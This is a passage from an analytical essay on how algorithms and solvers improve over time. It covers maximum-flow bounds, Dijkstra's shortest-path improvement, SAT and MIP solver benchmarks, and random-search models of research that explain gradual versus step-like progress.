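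Early in 1998, before Goldberg and Rao's paper, successive bounds included nm log^2 n, nm log n and nm log(n^2/m), each closer to nm than the last. A forecaster who fitted a smooth curve to them would have predicted a floor near 10^13 operations for this network. A floor there was plausible because a flow can break up into as many as m routes of up to n edges each, so just writing out the routes can take about nm steps.

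This argument applied to only one way of writing down the answer. An algorithm can also report a flow as one number per edge, which takes only m numbers. The proven limit was therefore the time needed to read the network, about 10^7 operations. The forecaster would have estimated room for 1.2 factors of ten of improvement, when the proofs allowed for 7.2.

For integer capacities, Goldberg and Rao beat the supposed floor that same year, at least for large enough networks. Their bound suggested a new floor, because it came within logarithmic factors of the best bound for the easier case where every capacity is 1, and that bound had stood since the 1970s. The new floor was not the limit either, since the 2022 bound grows more slowly by a factor of nearly √m.

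The same forecast, based on shrinking refinements, has so far held up for arbitrary capacities, where no one has beaten nm by a factor that grows as a power of the network's size. It failed for the other version of the problem. The latest refinements looked the same in both cases because the algorithms of 1983 and 1988 set the records for both.

The long flat stretch after 1998 also leaves out a lot of progress on related problems. According to MIT News' *First improvement of fundamental algorithm in 10 years*, from 2010, new algorithms used to appear once or twice a year, but the pace slowed as researchers came to understand the problem better. The article announced an algorithm by Christiano, Kelner and colleagues that finds approximately maximum flows in networks whose links work in both directions, so it would not count as an improvement in the table. Chen and colleagues give its bound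 as mn^(1/3) divided by ε^(8/3), where ε is the permitted error, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error of 1%, this comes to about 2 × 10^14 operations, or 20 times Goldberg and Rao's bound for finding an exact maximum flow.

The new technique mattered more than this bound. The computer scientist John Hopcroft told MIT News that he expected a number of results within four or five years. By 2014, researchers had approximate algorithms that ran in almost linear time, and Mądry had an exact algorithm for networks with unit capacities that took about m^(10/7) operations. Progress on these easier versions gave more reason to expect a large step than the record for the full problem did. But Hopcroft's one good guess doesn't show that experts can reliably predict such steps.

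For integer capacities, the 2022 bound leaves little room for asymptotic improvement. Every algorithm has to read the m edges, so further work can only reduce the factor by which the bound exceeds m. *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles* (Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026) still describes as a goal nearly linear time, in which that factor would be only a power of log m.

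### Is the new algorithm faster in practice?

There is no good evidence yet that the 2022 algorithm is faster than existing programs. Its bound doesn't settle the question even on paper, because the factor m^o(1) could be enormous. van den Brand, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear Time Algorithms for Decremental Graphs*, write this factor as:

e^(c (log m)^(7/8) log log m)

The proof gives no value for the constant c. If c is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the factor is about 6 × 10^13 at 10 million edges. The total would then be 10^22 operations, more than any other entry in the table. To match Goldberg and Rao's 10^13, c would have to be about a third. With c = 1, the new bound would fall below m^1.5 only for networks whose number of edges has more than 100 trillion digits. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual run could be much faster.

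Van den Brand and colleagues reduced the exponent from 7/8 to 3/4. If c = 1 in both bounds, the hidden factor falls by about 10,000x, to about 5 × 10^9. A table that lists both bounds as m^(1+o(1)) doesn't show this gain. The actual gain could be quite different, because c may differ between the two bounds.

The algorithm is also hard to implement. Van den Brand and colleagues describe its data structure as "quite involved", and much of the later work has tried to simplify it. Kyng and colleagues extract the cycles directly from a structure that tracks distances. Li and Wice (2026), in *Maximum Flow Without the Outer IPM*, achieve m^(1+o(1)) time without the interior point method used in earlier almost-linear algorithms. Both papers are theoretical, and neither changes the leading power of m.

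Bernstein, Blikstad and colleagues took a different approach in *Combinatorial Maximum Flow via Weighted Push-Relabel on Shortcut Graphs* (2025), and wrote a full C++ implementation to show how simple their algorithm is. Its bound is n^2 log U, again with logarithmic factors hidden, which is near the limit for dense networks, where m is close to n^2. On the sparse network in the table, the bound is at least 2 × 10^13, no better than Goldberg and Rao's.

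Theory and practice had separated long before 2022. Dynamic trees gave the best bounds of the 1980s, but practical programs still did not use them in 2014, because most real networks are easy and the trees have large constant factors. The fastest general-purpose programs then used push-relabel with extra shortcuts. For image processing, many people used an algorithm by Boykov and Kolmogorov that was fast on images, although nobody had proved a polynomial bound for it. A chart of actual running times would therefore have its steps in different places from a chart of proven bounds.

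### A famous step that gains about 20%

In 2025, Ran Duan and four colleagues ended another long plateau with *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths*. The problem is to find the shortest routes from one node to all the others. Dijkstra's algorithm visits nodes in order of distance, which means sorting them, and its best bound had been m + n log n since the 1980s. The new algorithm avoids a complete sort and has a bound of m log^(2/3) n.

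For a road network with a million junctions and 2.5 million one-way road segments, Dijkstra's bound gives 2.5 million + 19.9 million = 22.4 million operations, ignoring constant factors. Since log^(2/3) n is about 7.35, the new bound gives 2.5 million × 7.35 = 18.4 million, a gain of 1.22x, or 0.09 factors of ten. With the 10 million edges used for maximum flow, Dijkstra's bound is smaller, at 30 million operations against 74 million. At a million nodes, the new bound is smaller only if there are fewer than about 3.1 edges per node.

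The result is important because it shows that Dijkstra's algorithm is not optimal and that improvement was still possible after a long plateau. However, the improvement would hardly be visible in a chart of performance. A list that counts changes in asymptotic complexity gives it the same weight as the 2022 maximum-flow result, although the shortest-path result removes a factor of at most about the cube root of log n and the maximum-flow result removes a factor of nearly the square root of m. The size of an improvement therefore can't be judged reliably by how long it took to arrive or how much its proof is admired.

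### What one history can establish

Maximum flow shows that improvements can shrink even when a problem is far from exhausted. Whether progress looks gradual or stepwise can also depend on details such as whether capacities are integers, and the best known result for one version of the problem can stay the same while easier versions improve rapidly.

The history of maximum flow can't show how often large steps follow small ones. The problem is an attractive example because of its dramatic late breakthrough, and a problem whose refinements died out would be less likely to have its history told. Maximum flow has also attracted far more work than most problems, and with less attention it might have stayed at the 1988 bound. Estimating the chance of a late jump requires families chosen without regard to how their histories ended, which is why the census took its problems from textbooks.

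## Why do solvers and game programs improve more smoothly than textbook algorithms?

Programs improve more smoothly than the textbook algorithms in the census mainly because a program has many parts and its score is an average over many test problems. Better engineering and faster hardware also bring frequent small gains, which a count of asymptotic improvements leaves out. But these programs sometimes improve in jumps too. Individual test problems have gone from unsolvable to easy in one step, and one release of a leading optimization program was ten times as fast as the previous one.

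### Six domains

For her 2013 survey, Grace collected whatever performance data were easy to find. Her domains included Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and mixed-integer programming (MIP). MIP means finding the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some quantities, such as the number of trucks to send, must be whole numbers. Linear programming (LP) is the same problem without the whole-number requirement.

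| Domain | Measure | Typical gain | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT solvers | Time to solve competition problems | 12% to 29% less time a year | Very uneven from problem to problem |
| Chess | Elo rating of the best program | 50 points a year | Smooth from the 1960s, then one jump in 2008 and little progress after it |
| Go | Playing strength in stones | 1 stone a year | Fairly steady, but jumpy in one contest |
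| Factoring | Digits in the largest number factored | 5.5 digits a year | Fairly steady |
| Physics simulation | Effective computing speed | About as much from software as from hardware | Unclear |
| MIP solvers | Running time on fixed hardware | 2x a year | Some releases gained over five times as much as others |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy | Varies by task | Steeply slowing, with recent jumps in vision |

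The SAT figures come from the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. (Grace's summary gives 5% to 15% a year, a lower range than her tables.) For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions, the best running time fell by an average of 35% in two years. The reductions for individual problems were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%, so a 90% reduction was about as likely as a 10% one. A few problems took two to ten times longer than before.

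Progress on a single problem can be abrupt. In records kept by the SAT researcher João Marques-Silva, one problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. The solving time fell by a factor of about 16,000 in two years, then by a factor of 11 in the next five. Another problem remained unsolved throughout. Marques-Silva chose his examples to show fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware he used.

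Progress in chess programs looks smooth partly because computers got faster at a steady rate, and Grace attributes about half of the long-run gain to faster computers. On a rating list that held hardware constant, almost all the progress between 2006 and 2013 seems to have come in one jump, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead in 2008. Another list shows an even larger jump then, but its organizers switched to faster computers at the same time, which alone raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

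Go programs improved less smoothly in a contest against young human players. The handicap they needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and didn't change over another three-year period. Factoring records have improved steadily, but they are little evidence of progress in algorithms, because the computing time used to set each new record grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990.

Machine learning showed the clearest slowing. Accuracy at parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, then reached only 93.2% by 2008, though these figures come from different tests. In 2012, however, Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15% in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, while everyone else had about 25%.

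Grace warns that the domains she studied are probably not typical. People notice and report on problems where progress is fast, and some of her sources had a reason to make progress look impressive. The physics data, for instance, come from a report that argued for more large-scale simulation. She trusts competitions more, because their organizers choose the tests before anyone knows the results.

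This selection mainly affects how fast progress appears, but it may also affect its shape. A problem with a regular competition or paying customers gets continuous attention, so neglect is less likely to cause a long plateau. The data are also old. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a summary of the survey, notes that the findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning had sped up since.

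### The CPLEX release that gained a factor of ten

MIP solvers have the best release-by-release record, because companies sell them in numbered versions, and old and new versions can still run on the same machine. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) ran twelve versions of the commercial solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world models. He gave each version up to 30,000 seconds per model and measured the average speedup from each version to the next.

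Nearly every version was a clear improvement, and the speedups multiply to 29,000x, or 4.5 orders of magnitude. The largest came in 1998, when version 6.5 was more than 10 times as fast as version 6.0. Version 3.0 gained nearly 5.5x and version 2.1 gained 3.1x. On a logarithmic scale, version 6.5 accounts for over a fifth of the total progress, and these three upgrades together account for about half. The other eight averaged about 1.9x each.

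The 1998 jump came from ideas that mathematicians had been publishing for some thirty years. These included cutting planes, which are extra constraints that rule out fractional answers without removing any whole-number ones. Papers in 1983 and 1987 had shown, using modified commercial solvers, that such methods worked on real problems. But the companies kept selling essentially the algorithms of the 1970s, which Bixby blames on the success of those early programs. For version 6.5, the CPLEX developers set out to add as many of the unused ideas as they could, so theory that had built up gradually improved performance all at once.

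The jump is hard to see on a long chart. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) plotted Bixby's results by release date, including later results for a rival solver, Gurobi. They found that speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years, with surprising consistency. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about three and a half years of progress, but it makes only a small bump on a chart that covers nearly six factors of ten. They also note that Bixby was Gurobi's chief executive and had an incentive to show large gains.

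The total depends heavily on how the speedups are averaged. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier study by Lodi compared the first and last of the same CPLEX versions directly and found an average speedup of only 68x. Much of the difference probably comes from models that were too hard for the early versions. At each upgrade, Bixby left out models that neither version could solve, whereas a direct comparison in effect counts those years as bringing no progress on them. His figure therefore describes progress on the models that were solvable at the time.

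#### Linear programming stopped and restarted

LP has had long plateaus even though many people use it. The basic form of the main algorithms hardly changed from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, and specialists generally thought, wrongly, that LP programs had matured. In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar published a new kind of algorithm that worked in practice, which also revived interest in the older simplex method. Bixby measured an algorithmic speedup of 3,300x from 1988 to 2004. The dual simplex algorithm was one of the main contributors, although it dates from 1954 and people had used it almost exclusively as a subroutine for MIP. Bixby reports essentially no improvement in the standard LP algorithms between 2004 and 2012.

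Koch and colleagues found an average algorithmic gain of 9x for LP between about 2001 and 2020. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bixby, because Koch's group compared the fastest available solver for each problem at each date. They say that a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster, even though the best choice did. They also included the years before 2004 and let new solvers use eight processor threads.

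#### Has progress on MIP slowed?

For MIP, Koch and colleagues found an algorithmic gain of about 50x over the same two decades, while hardware became about 20 times as fast. The algorithmic gain averages 23% a year, far below Bixby's doubling every 13 months, but it counts only problems that the old solvers could finish. No old solver could solve another 149 problems in the test collection within 24 hours, and at least one modern solver can solve each of them.

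Older studies that Koch and colleagues review also suggest a slowdown. CPLEX became about 12x faster from 1997 to 2002, a period that includes the 1998 jump, and 4.7x faster over the next ten years, so its annual gain fell from 64% to 17%. Yet Bixby reports that Gurobi became 16x faster between 2009 and 2012. The studies used different models and time limits, and both choices strongly affect the result, so we can't tell from them whether MIP progress slowed.

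### Twenty years of SAT solvers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the effects of better software and better hardware by running old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

| Solver | Year | On the 1999 computer | On the 2019 computer |
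| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| Siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 77 to 106 problems, and old solvers on the new computer solved 71 to 93. On this set, two decades of better software therefore helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware. The researchers caution that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

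The experiment gives little evidence about whether solvers improved gradually or in steps, because it includes no solver released between 2003 and 2016. On the 2019 computer, the best result rises from 93 to 188 across that gap, and either one breakthrough or a hundred small improvements could have produced that rise. The three newest solvers also score close to the maximum of 200, which leaves little room to show further progress.

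Fichte and colleagues recount that in the early 1990s, most complete SAT solvers searched by trying values and backtracking when they failed. In the late 1990s, a group of methods called conflict-driven clause learning took over. With these methods, a solver that reaches a dead end works out which choices caused the conflict and adds a rule to avoid repeating them. Together with faster data structures and better ways to choose the next variable, this improved solvers so much that people in the field speak of a revolution. Many smaller improvements followed within the same framework.

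Grasp, an early solver with clause learning, appeared in 1996. That year, the time needed to solve Marques-Silva's example fell from half an hour to a fraction of a second. Grace's competition data begin in 2007, so they show how solvers improved within an established approach. A series that began in 1990 would probably look less smooth.

### Many independent parts

A modern solver combines many techniques. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) puts the cumulative gain in MIP solvers from 1991 to 2015 at 780,000x, independent of hardware, and credits it to advances in cutting planes, heuristics, branching rules, preprocessing and LP. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise finds that no single technique explains these solvers' progress.

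A simple model shows how much smoothing this can produce. Suppose a program has N components, and each improves at random moments, on average q times a year. Each improvement multiplies the program's speed by the same factor, so it adds the same amount J to the logarithm of performance. If the improvements are independent, their number over T years follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The mean is NqT, so:

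expected progress = J × NqT

standard deviation of progress = J × sqrt(NqT)

relative variation = 1 / sqrt(NqT)

The relative variation in a program's progress per decade doesn't depend on the size of the jumps. If each component improves once every 30 years on average, a program with one component averages a third of a jump per decade. The relative variation is 1 / sqrt(1/3), or about 170%, and 72% of decades bring no progress at all. With 100 components, the program averages 33 jumps per decade and the relative variation is 17%. The program as a whole almost never stops improving, even though each component still has just as many long plateaus.

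Unequal jumps weaken this effect. Suppose 99 of the 100 components make jumps of 12% and the last makes jumps of 10x, which are about 20 times as large on a logarithmic scale. The relative variation over a decade then rises from 17% to about 33%, even though the last component supplies only a sixth of the expected progress.

The components of a real solver aren't independent. Koch and colleagues explain that one preprocessing step can remove variables, which lets another step remove more. When developers switch one feature off, others often make up part of the loss. Developers can also release many improvements together, as they did with CPLEX 6.5, and then the gains don't average out into a smooth trend because they all arrive at once.

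Averaging also affects how progress ends. If a program's components stop improving at different times, the program's overall progress slows gradually, even if each component made one last large jump and then never improved again.

### Many test problems

A benchmark score averages over problems as well as components. If each of 1,000 test problems became 100 times faster to solve in a single year, chosen at random for each problem from a 50-year period, about 20 would speed up in a typical year. The geometric mean speed would rise by a fairly steady 10% a year. Someone who cares about only one of these problems would see no progress in 49 of the years and a 100x gain in the other.

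Real solvers behave somewhat like this. When Koch and colleagues ran nine selected MIP problems with old solvers on an old computer and new solvers on a new one, the combined speedup ranged from 33x to nearly 44,000x. The speedup was largest on problems where the new solvers had far fewer possibilities to search. Hernandez and Brown attribute part of the CPLEX record's smoothness to this kind of averaging. Averaging doesn't smooth out an improvement that helps most problems, which is why the 1998 release still stands out in Bixby's data.

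The census of textbook algorithms has no such averaging, because it judges each algorithm by its worst case.

### Gains that complexity doesn't measure

Much of the progress in solvers would not show up in the census, which counts a move from one exponential algorithm to another as zero improvement. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT or MIP, so even the 29,000x gain in CPLEX could count as zero.

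Some of these gains come from making the same method run faster. Koch and colleagues mention linear algebra that skips zeros more effectively, highly tuned subroutines, and programs that use several processors. Developers can make such changes in almost any year, without waiting for a new theorem. Other gains come from tricks that recognize a structure common in practice, such as symmetry, and help only the problems that have it.

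A theoretical advance can also have almost no effect on running times. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Virginia Williams and Josh Alman posted an O(n^2.9995) algorithm for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. An Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea. The result refutes a roughly 50-year-old conjecture that no algorithm could beat n^3 by a power of n. For a million points, however, n^2.9995 is only 0.7% smaller than n^3, ignoring constant factors.

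### Faster computers and waiting ideas

One conjecture is that algorithms improve steadily because hardware does. On this view, there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but computers are too slow to explore most of them. As machines get faster each year, people can test more ideas, and some turn out to be better than existing methods.

Another version is that people already know better algorithms whose overhead is too large for current machines. Suppose one method takes n^2 operations and another takes 1,000 n log n. The second is faster only when n is above about 14,000, so it is useless until computers can handle problems of that size. If many such methods exist, each with a different threshold, steady hardware growth will bring them into use one after another.

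Bixby recounts, for example, that an early commercial MIP solver ran on a computer with only tape storage, which forced it to search in an inefficient order. The IBM 360 machines of the 1970s made it possible to try methods that had been unworkable. The 2012 jump in image recognition is another example. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of neural network involved, told one of Grace's colleagues that the method was well established and that an extremely efficient implementation on graphics processors had made the difference.

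The results of Fichte and colleagues support the same conclusion. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the 2019 computer but the worst of the three modern solvers on the 1999 one. Siege was the best of the old solvers on the 2019 computer and the worst of them on the 1999 one. Both solvers seem to need fast hardware to outperform their peers, although compatibility problems with such old machines could also have affected the results.

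Individual processors stopped getting much faster in the 2000s, while computers gained more of them. If the conjecture is right, progress should therefore slow for sequential algorithms and continue for parallel ones. In LP, the simplex method is hard to run in parallel. Bixby observed that barrier methods, which parallelize well, were increasingly the fastest for large problems. According to Koch and colleagues, none of the leading LP and MIP solvers used graphics processors in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* now lists their growing use in LP as a source of continuing progress.

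Hardware can't be the whole explanation, however. The ideas in CPLEX 6.5 had already worked on 1980s computers, but no one put them into a commercial product for another decade.

### What share of progress comes from big jumps?

In an online exchange about how algorithms improve, one participant guessed that about 10% of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps and the rest from relatively smooth improvement. His guess covered problems that people care about, at sizes ordinary computers can handle, and he expected big jumps to account for a smaller share on the problems people care about most. In his experience, people usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly. He allowed exceptions for obscure problems and for cases where a new algorithm improves the worst case but an existing one already works well in practice.

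This was an informal guess, and the CPLEX record shows how much such a figure depends on what counts as a jump. If version 6.5 counts as one jump, it alone accounts for over a fifth of the progress. If it counts as dozens of modest improvements released together, big jumps could account for well under 10%.

The other participant objected that new ideas can still be abrupt. His example was merge sort, which cuts the number of operations from about n^2 for simple sorting methods to n log n. He conceded that performance advances much more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into performance takes money, work and further ideas. But he thought it still mattered whether a new idea quickly leads to a reasonably good first version.

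That first version may matter more than the aggregate to someone who needs to do one particular task. SAT solvers as a group improved by a modest percentage each year in the competitions, but clause learning made it practical to solve some problems that had been impractical shortly before. Aggregate performance can also improve less smoothly than the ideas behind it, since the theory in CPLEX 6.5 took thirty years to develop and reached users in a single release.

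## What kinds of research process produce each pattern?

A simple model of research can produce both gradual slowing and step-like exhaustion. In this model, each research attempt is a random draw from a fixed pool of possible ideas, and people use the best idea found so far. If researchers make the same number of attempts every year, improvements become rarer. Whether they also become smaller depends on how the ideas' quality is distributed.

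Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, used this kind of search to explain why manufacturing costs fall as factories gain experience, why improvements are irregular, and why they eventually stop. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, applied it to whole economies to explain why the rate of patenting in the United States had stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers grew dramatically. He argued that techniques become harder to beat as they get better, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

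### Why improvements become rarer

Suppose researchers have tried n ideas, all drawn independently from the same pool, and no two are equally good. Each idea is equally likely to be the best of the n, so the chance that the latest one is the best is 1/n. Statisticians call such a draw a record. As Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*, the result is the same for any distribution of quality. The expected number of records after n draws, counting the first draw as one, is:

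1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

This gives about 7.5 records in 1,000 draws and 14.4 in a million, so the last 999,000 draws produce slightly fewer records than the first 1,000.

The waits follow from the same rule. The chance that draw n + 1 is not a record is n/(n + 1), the chance that the next one is not is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and so on. Multiplying these together gives the chance of no record after draw n, up to and including draw m:

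n/(n + 1) × (n + 1)/(n + 2) × ... × (m – 1)/m = n/m

This chance is one half when m = 2n, so the median wait equals the number of draws already made. After 1,000 draws, the next record has an even chance of taking more than another 1,000 draws and a 10% chance of taking more than another 9,000. Very long waits are likely enough to make the average wait infinite.

Krug also shows that records are independent of each other. Neither an earlier record nor a long plateau changes the chance of a record on a later draw, which depends only on the total number of draws. In this model, then, a recent jump is no sign that a field has become more productive.

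These formulas come close to the census of textbook algorithms. If steady work on a problem began in 1950, the chance of an improvement is 1 – 20/30 = 33% in the 1970s and 1 – 60/70 = 14% in the 2010s. In the census, the share of algorithm families that improved fell from 33% to 7% between those decades. Much of that decline could therefore have happened without any change in effort or any limit on progress. However, the 1950 starting date is an assumption, and the amount of work on these problems surely varied.

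### When the steps also shrink

The 1/n rule determines how often records come, but their size depends on the distribution of ideas. Let y again be the logarithm of performance in factors of ten, and suppose the share of ideas better than y is:

share better than y = e^(–y/b)

If the quality of new ideas has an exponential tail, then among ideas that beat the current best, the share that beat it by more than s is e^(–s/b), however good the current best is. Every record therefore adds b on average. If b = 0.5 on a log10 scale, a typical record multiplies performance by about 3, no matter how many records came before it. Expected progress is b times the expected number of records, or 3.7 factors of ten after 1,000 ideas and 7.2 after a million.

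Performance itself then follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few ideas are far better than the rest. Kortum proves that this is the only distribution that keeps the average proportional step the same at every level. But *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on his model, points out that with a constant number of researchers, the frequency of improvements still falls towards zero. Progress then runs out in steps because improvements become rarer while their average proportional size stays the same.

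Suppose instead that y is spread uniformly between 0 and a ceiling L. An idea that beats the current best is equally likely to land anywhere between that best and the ceiling, so each record halves the remaining gap on average. If the ceiling is 6 factors of ten above the starting point, the average gap is 3 after one record and 1.5 after two. After ten records it is 0.006, which leaves room for an improvement of just over 1%. The steps therefore shrink, and the waits between them lengthen because the 1/n rule applies to this distribution too.

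These cases are easy to confuse when the data are costs. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of Muth's model in which costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each success halves the cost on average, much as each record halves the gap below a ceiling. But each halving is the same proportional gain, so y has an exponential tail and no ceiling.

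Steps can also shrink when there is no ceiling. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, worked out how the best of many draws grows under different distributions. For a normal distribution, it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected best by 0.97 standard deviations, but going from 100,000 to a million raises it by only 0.48. Both intervals contain about 2.3 new records on average, so the later steps are about half as large. A series of shrinking improvements is therefore weak evidence of a nearby limit.

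Economists have looked for the shape of the tail in patent data, with conflicting results. If improvements are proportionally large, a constant number each year can sustain steady growth, but if they keep shrinking, the number must rise. Kortum found little trend in US patents by domestic inventors, which suggests large improvements. Jones points to sharp rises in patents and academic publications as evidence that individual ideas are small. They may differ partly because they count different things, since Kortum notes that including foreign inventors would give his series a clear upward trend. Neither data set measures improvements to a particular algorithm family.

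### How research effort changes the waits

So far, each year has brought the same number of draws. If effort varies, the argument behind the 1/n rule still works, because the best idea so far is equally likely to be any of the ideas tried:

chance of a record this year = attempts this year / all attempts so far

If attempts grow by 5% a year for long enough, each year's attempts settle at about 4.8% of all attempts to date. The chance of a record is then 4.8% every year, and the average wait stays at about 21 years. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses this reasoning to explain why the rate of patenting stayed flat while US research employment grew sixfold over four decades.

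The same formula shows when growth in effort is not enough to explain how often records occur. Krug recounts how Yang used it to study Olympic records. Yang estimated that the population athletes come from grew by about 8% between Games, which implies a 7.4% chance of a new record in a given event. Records were actually much more frequent, so he concluded that population growth was not the main cause. Later models assumed instead that the athletes were improving. The equivalent in research is a pool of ideas that gets better over time.

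A plateau may mean only that effort has stopped growing. Suppose attempts have grown by 5% a year for a long time and then level off. The total so far equals about 21 years of work at the current rate, so the chance of no record in the next 40 years is 21/(21 + 40), or 34%. With the same pool of ideas, the chance would be 14% if attempts kept growing at 5% a year. It would be 42/82, or 51%, if attempts fell by half, because the total so far would then equal about 42 years of work at the new rate.

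Whether progress slows gradually or in steps thus depends on both the distribution of ideas and the growth of effort:

| Distribution of log performance | Steady effort | Effort growing at a constant percentage rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential tail | Same average step, longer waits: step-like exhaustion | Same average step, steady waits: no slowing |
| Uniform up to a ceiling | Smaller steps, longer waits | Smaller steps, steady waits: smooth deceleration |

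In the bottom right case, the average gap between performance and the ceiling shrinks by a constant percentage each year, as it does late in a logistic curve. In the top right case, progress would start to slow if effort stopped growing. Someone who saw only the performance curve could easily mistake a change in funding for a shortage of ideas.

### Why the average of stepped histories is smooth

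Suppose 1,000 algorithm families each get one draw a year from a pool with an exponential tail. On average, 100 of them improve in year 10 and 20 improve in year 50. A typical improvement is as large in year 50 as in year 10, but average log performance across the families rises only a fifth as fast. This average follows a smooth curve that gradually flattens, although every family is going through step-like exhaustion.

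Kortum relies on this effect to get steady productivity growth from random discoveries. Some patents in his model are major advances and others are minor, but the differences average out across many products. Averaging over the components of a solver has the same effect, so the shape of an aggregate curve is poor evidence about the individual histories in it. Gains in the average can shrink because improvements get smaller or because fewer families improve.

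### When the pool of ideas changes

The main objection to this model is that the pool doesn't stay fixed. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research*, distinguished applied research, which searches a given distribution, from basic research, which shifts it. In their model, technology eventually improves at the same rate as basic knowledge, so a plateau could reflect a lack of new science rather than too few attempts. *Innovation as a search process* gives a simple version of a shifting pool. If the worst new idea gets better in proportion to the best existing one, a constant number of researchers can make improvements at a constant rate.

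Jones defends the fixed pool by defining it as every technology that could ever exist. People had to invent the telephone and the semiconductor before the smartphone, but the set of possible technologies never changed. This definition is consistent, but it makes the pool less useful for forecasting because researchers can reach only part of it at any given time. Paradigms, recombination and interdependent components are three ways of describing that part.

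#### Successive paradigms

Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, compared technologies to scientific research programs, in which people share methods and a view of which problems matter. According to Dosi, change is continuous while engineers refine one paradigm and discontinuous when a new one replaces it. Richard Foster's well-known version from 1986 describes refinement as an S-curve, which levels off as the approach nears its physical or architectural limits. A series of paradigms then gives a stack of logistic curves:

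y(t) = sum of L_i / (1 + exp(-k_i(t - t_i)))

L_i is the number of factors of ten that the i-th paradigm adds, and k_i and t_i are the steepness and midpoint of its curve.

For example, suppose two paradigms each add 3 factors of ten to performance, with k = 0.5 and midpoints in years 10 and 40. In year 25, performance is improving by 0.4% a year, and a curve fitted to the record so far would put the ceiling at 3 factors of ten, when the true ceiling is 6. By year 40, performance is more than doubling every year.

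This account combines both patterns. Improvements within a paradigm get smaller, while large gains come from new paradigms at irregular intervals. Linear programming fits this account well, since it started improving again after Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm. A new paradigm may also perform worse than the old one at first, and its progress then won't appear on a chart of the best known performance until it catches up.

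The theory doesn't predict when the next paradigm will arrive or how much it will add. People often recognize paradigms only in hindsight, and enough S-curves can fit almost any history. A forecaster who sees a curve flatten still has to decide whether the field has run out of ideas or only the current approach has.

#### Recombining old ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, where a station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. Each success adds to the stock that can be combined next. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 initial ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of these work, the first round yields 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then form 6,076 new pairs, which yield 61 more ideas. Continuing the calculation gives about 109, 288 and 1,332 new ideas in the next three rounds.

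Discoveries thus become more frequent, whereas they become less frequent with a fixed pool and steady effort. But the fifth round requires more than 130,000 tests, 27 times as many as the first. Weitzman's main conclusion is that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. Once testing is the limit, the number of attempts depends on research effort again, and the waits between discoveries can lengthen as they do with a fixed pool.

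Jones combines this account with the model of random draws. If any subset of N ingredients is a possible recipe, there are 2^N recipes, and each new ingredient doubles that number. Half of the recipes are then new, so the new ingredient has a one-half chance of producing a record, however many ingredients came before. If ingredients arrive at a steady rate, the waits between records don't lengthen.

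The sizes of the steps depend on the distribution of performance. In Jones's simplest example, performance itself, rather than its logarithm, is exponentially distributed. Each new ingredient then raises the expected best performance by the same absolute amount, which is a gain of about 1% when there are already 100 ingredients. Steady percentage growth therefore requires a growing number of new ingredients each year. Individual combinations can still bring large gains, as the maximum-flow algorithms of 2021 and 2022 did.

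The main weakness of Jones's model is that it assumes people learn the value of every possible combination of ingredients, not just the ones researchers try. Forty ingredients give about a trillion combinations, and most are probably useless. It is also unclear how many of the world's new ideas are relevant ingredients for a narrow problem such as sorting a list.

#### Components that depend on each other

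McNerney and colleagues model a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes d – 1 others. An attempt picks a component at random, draws new costs for all d affected components, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. After many attempts, t, the average cost follows:

cost ∝ t^(-1/(γd))

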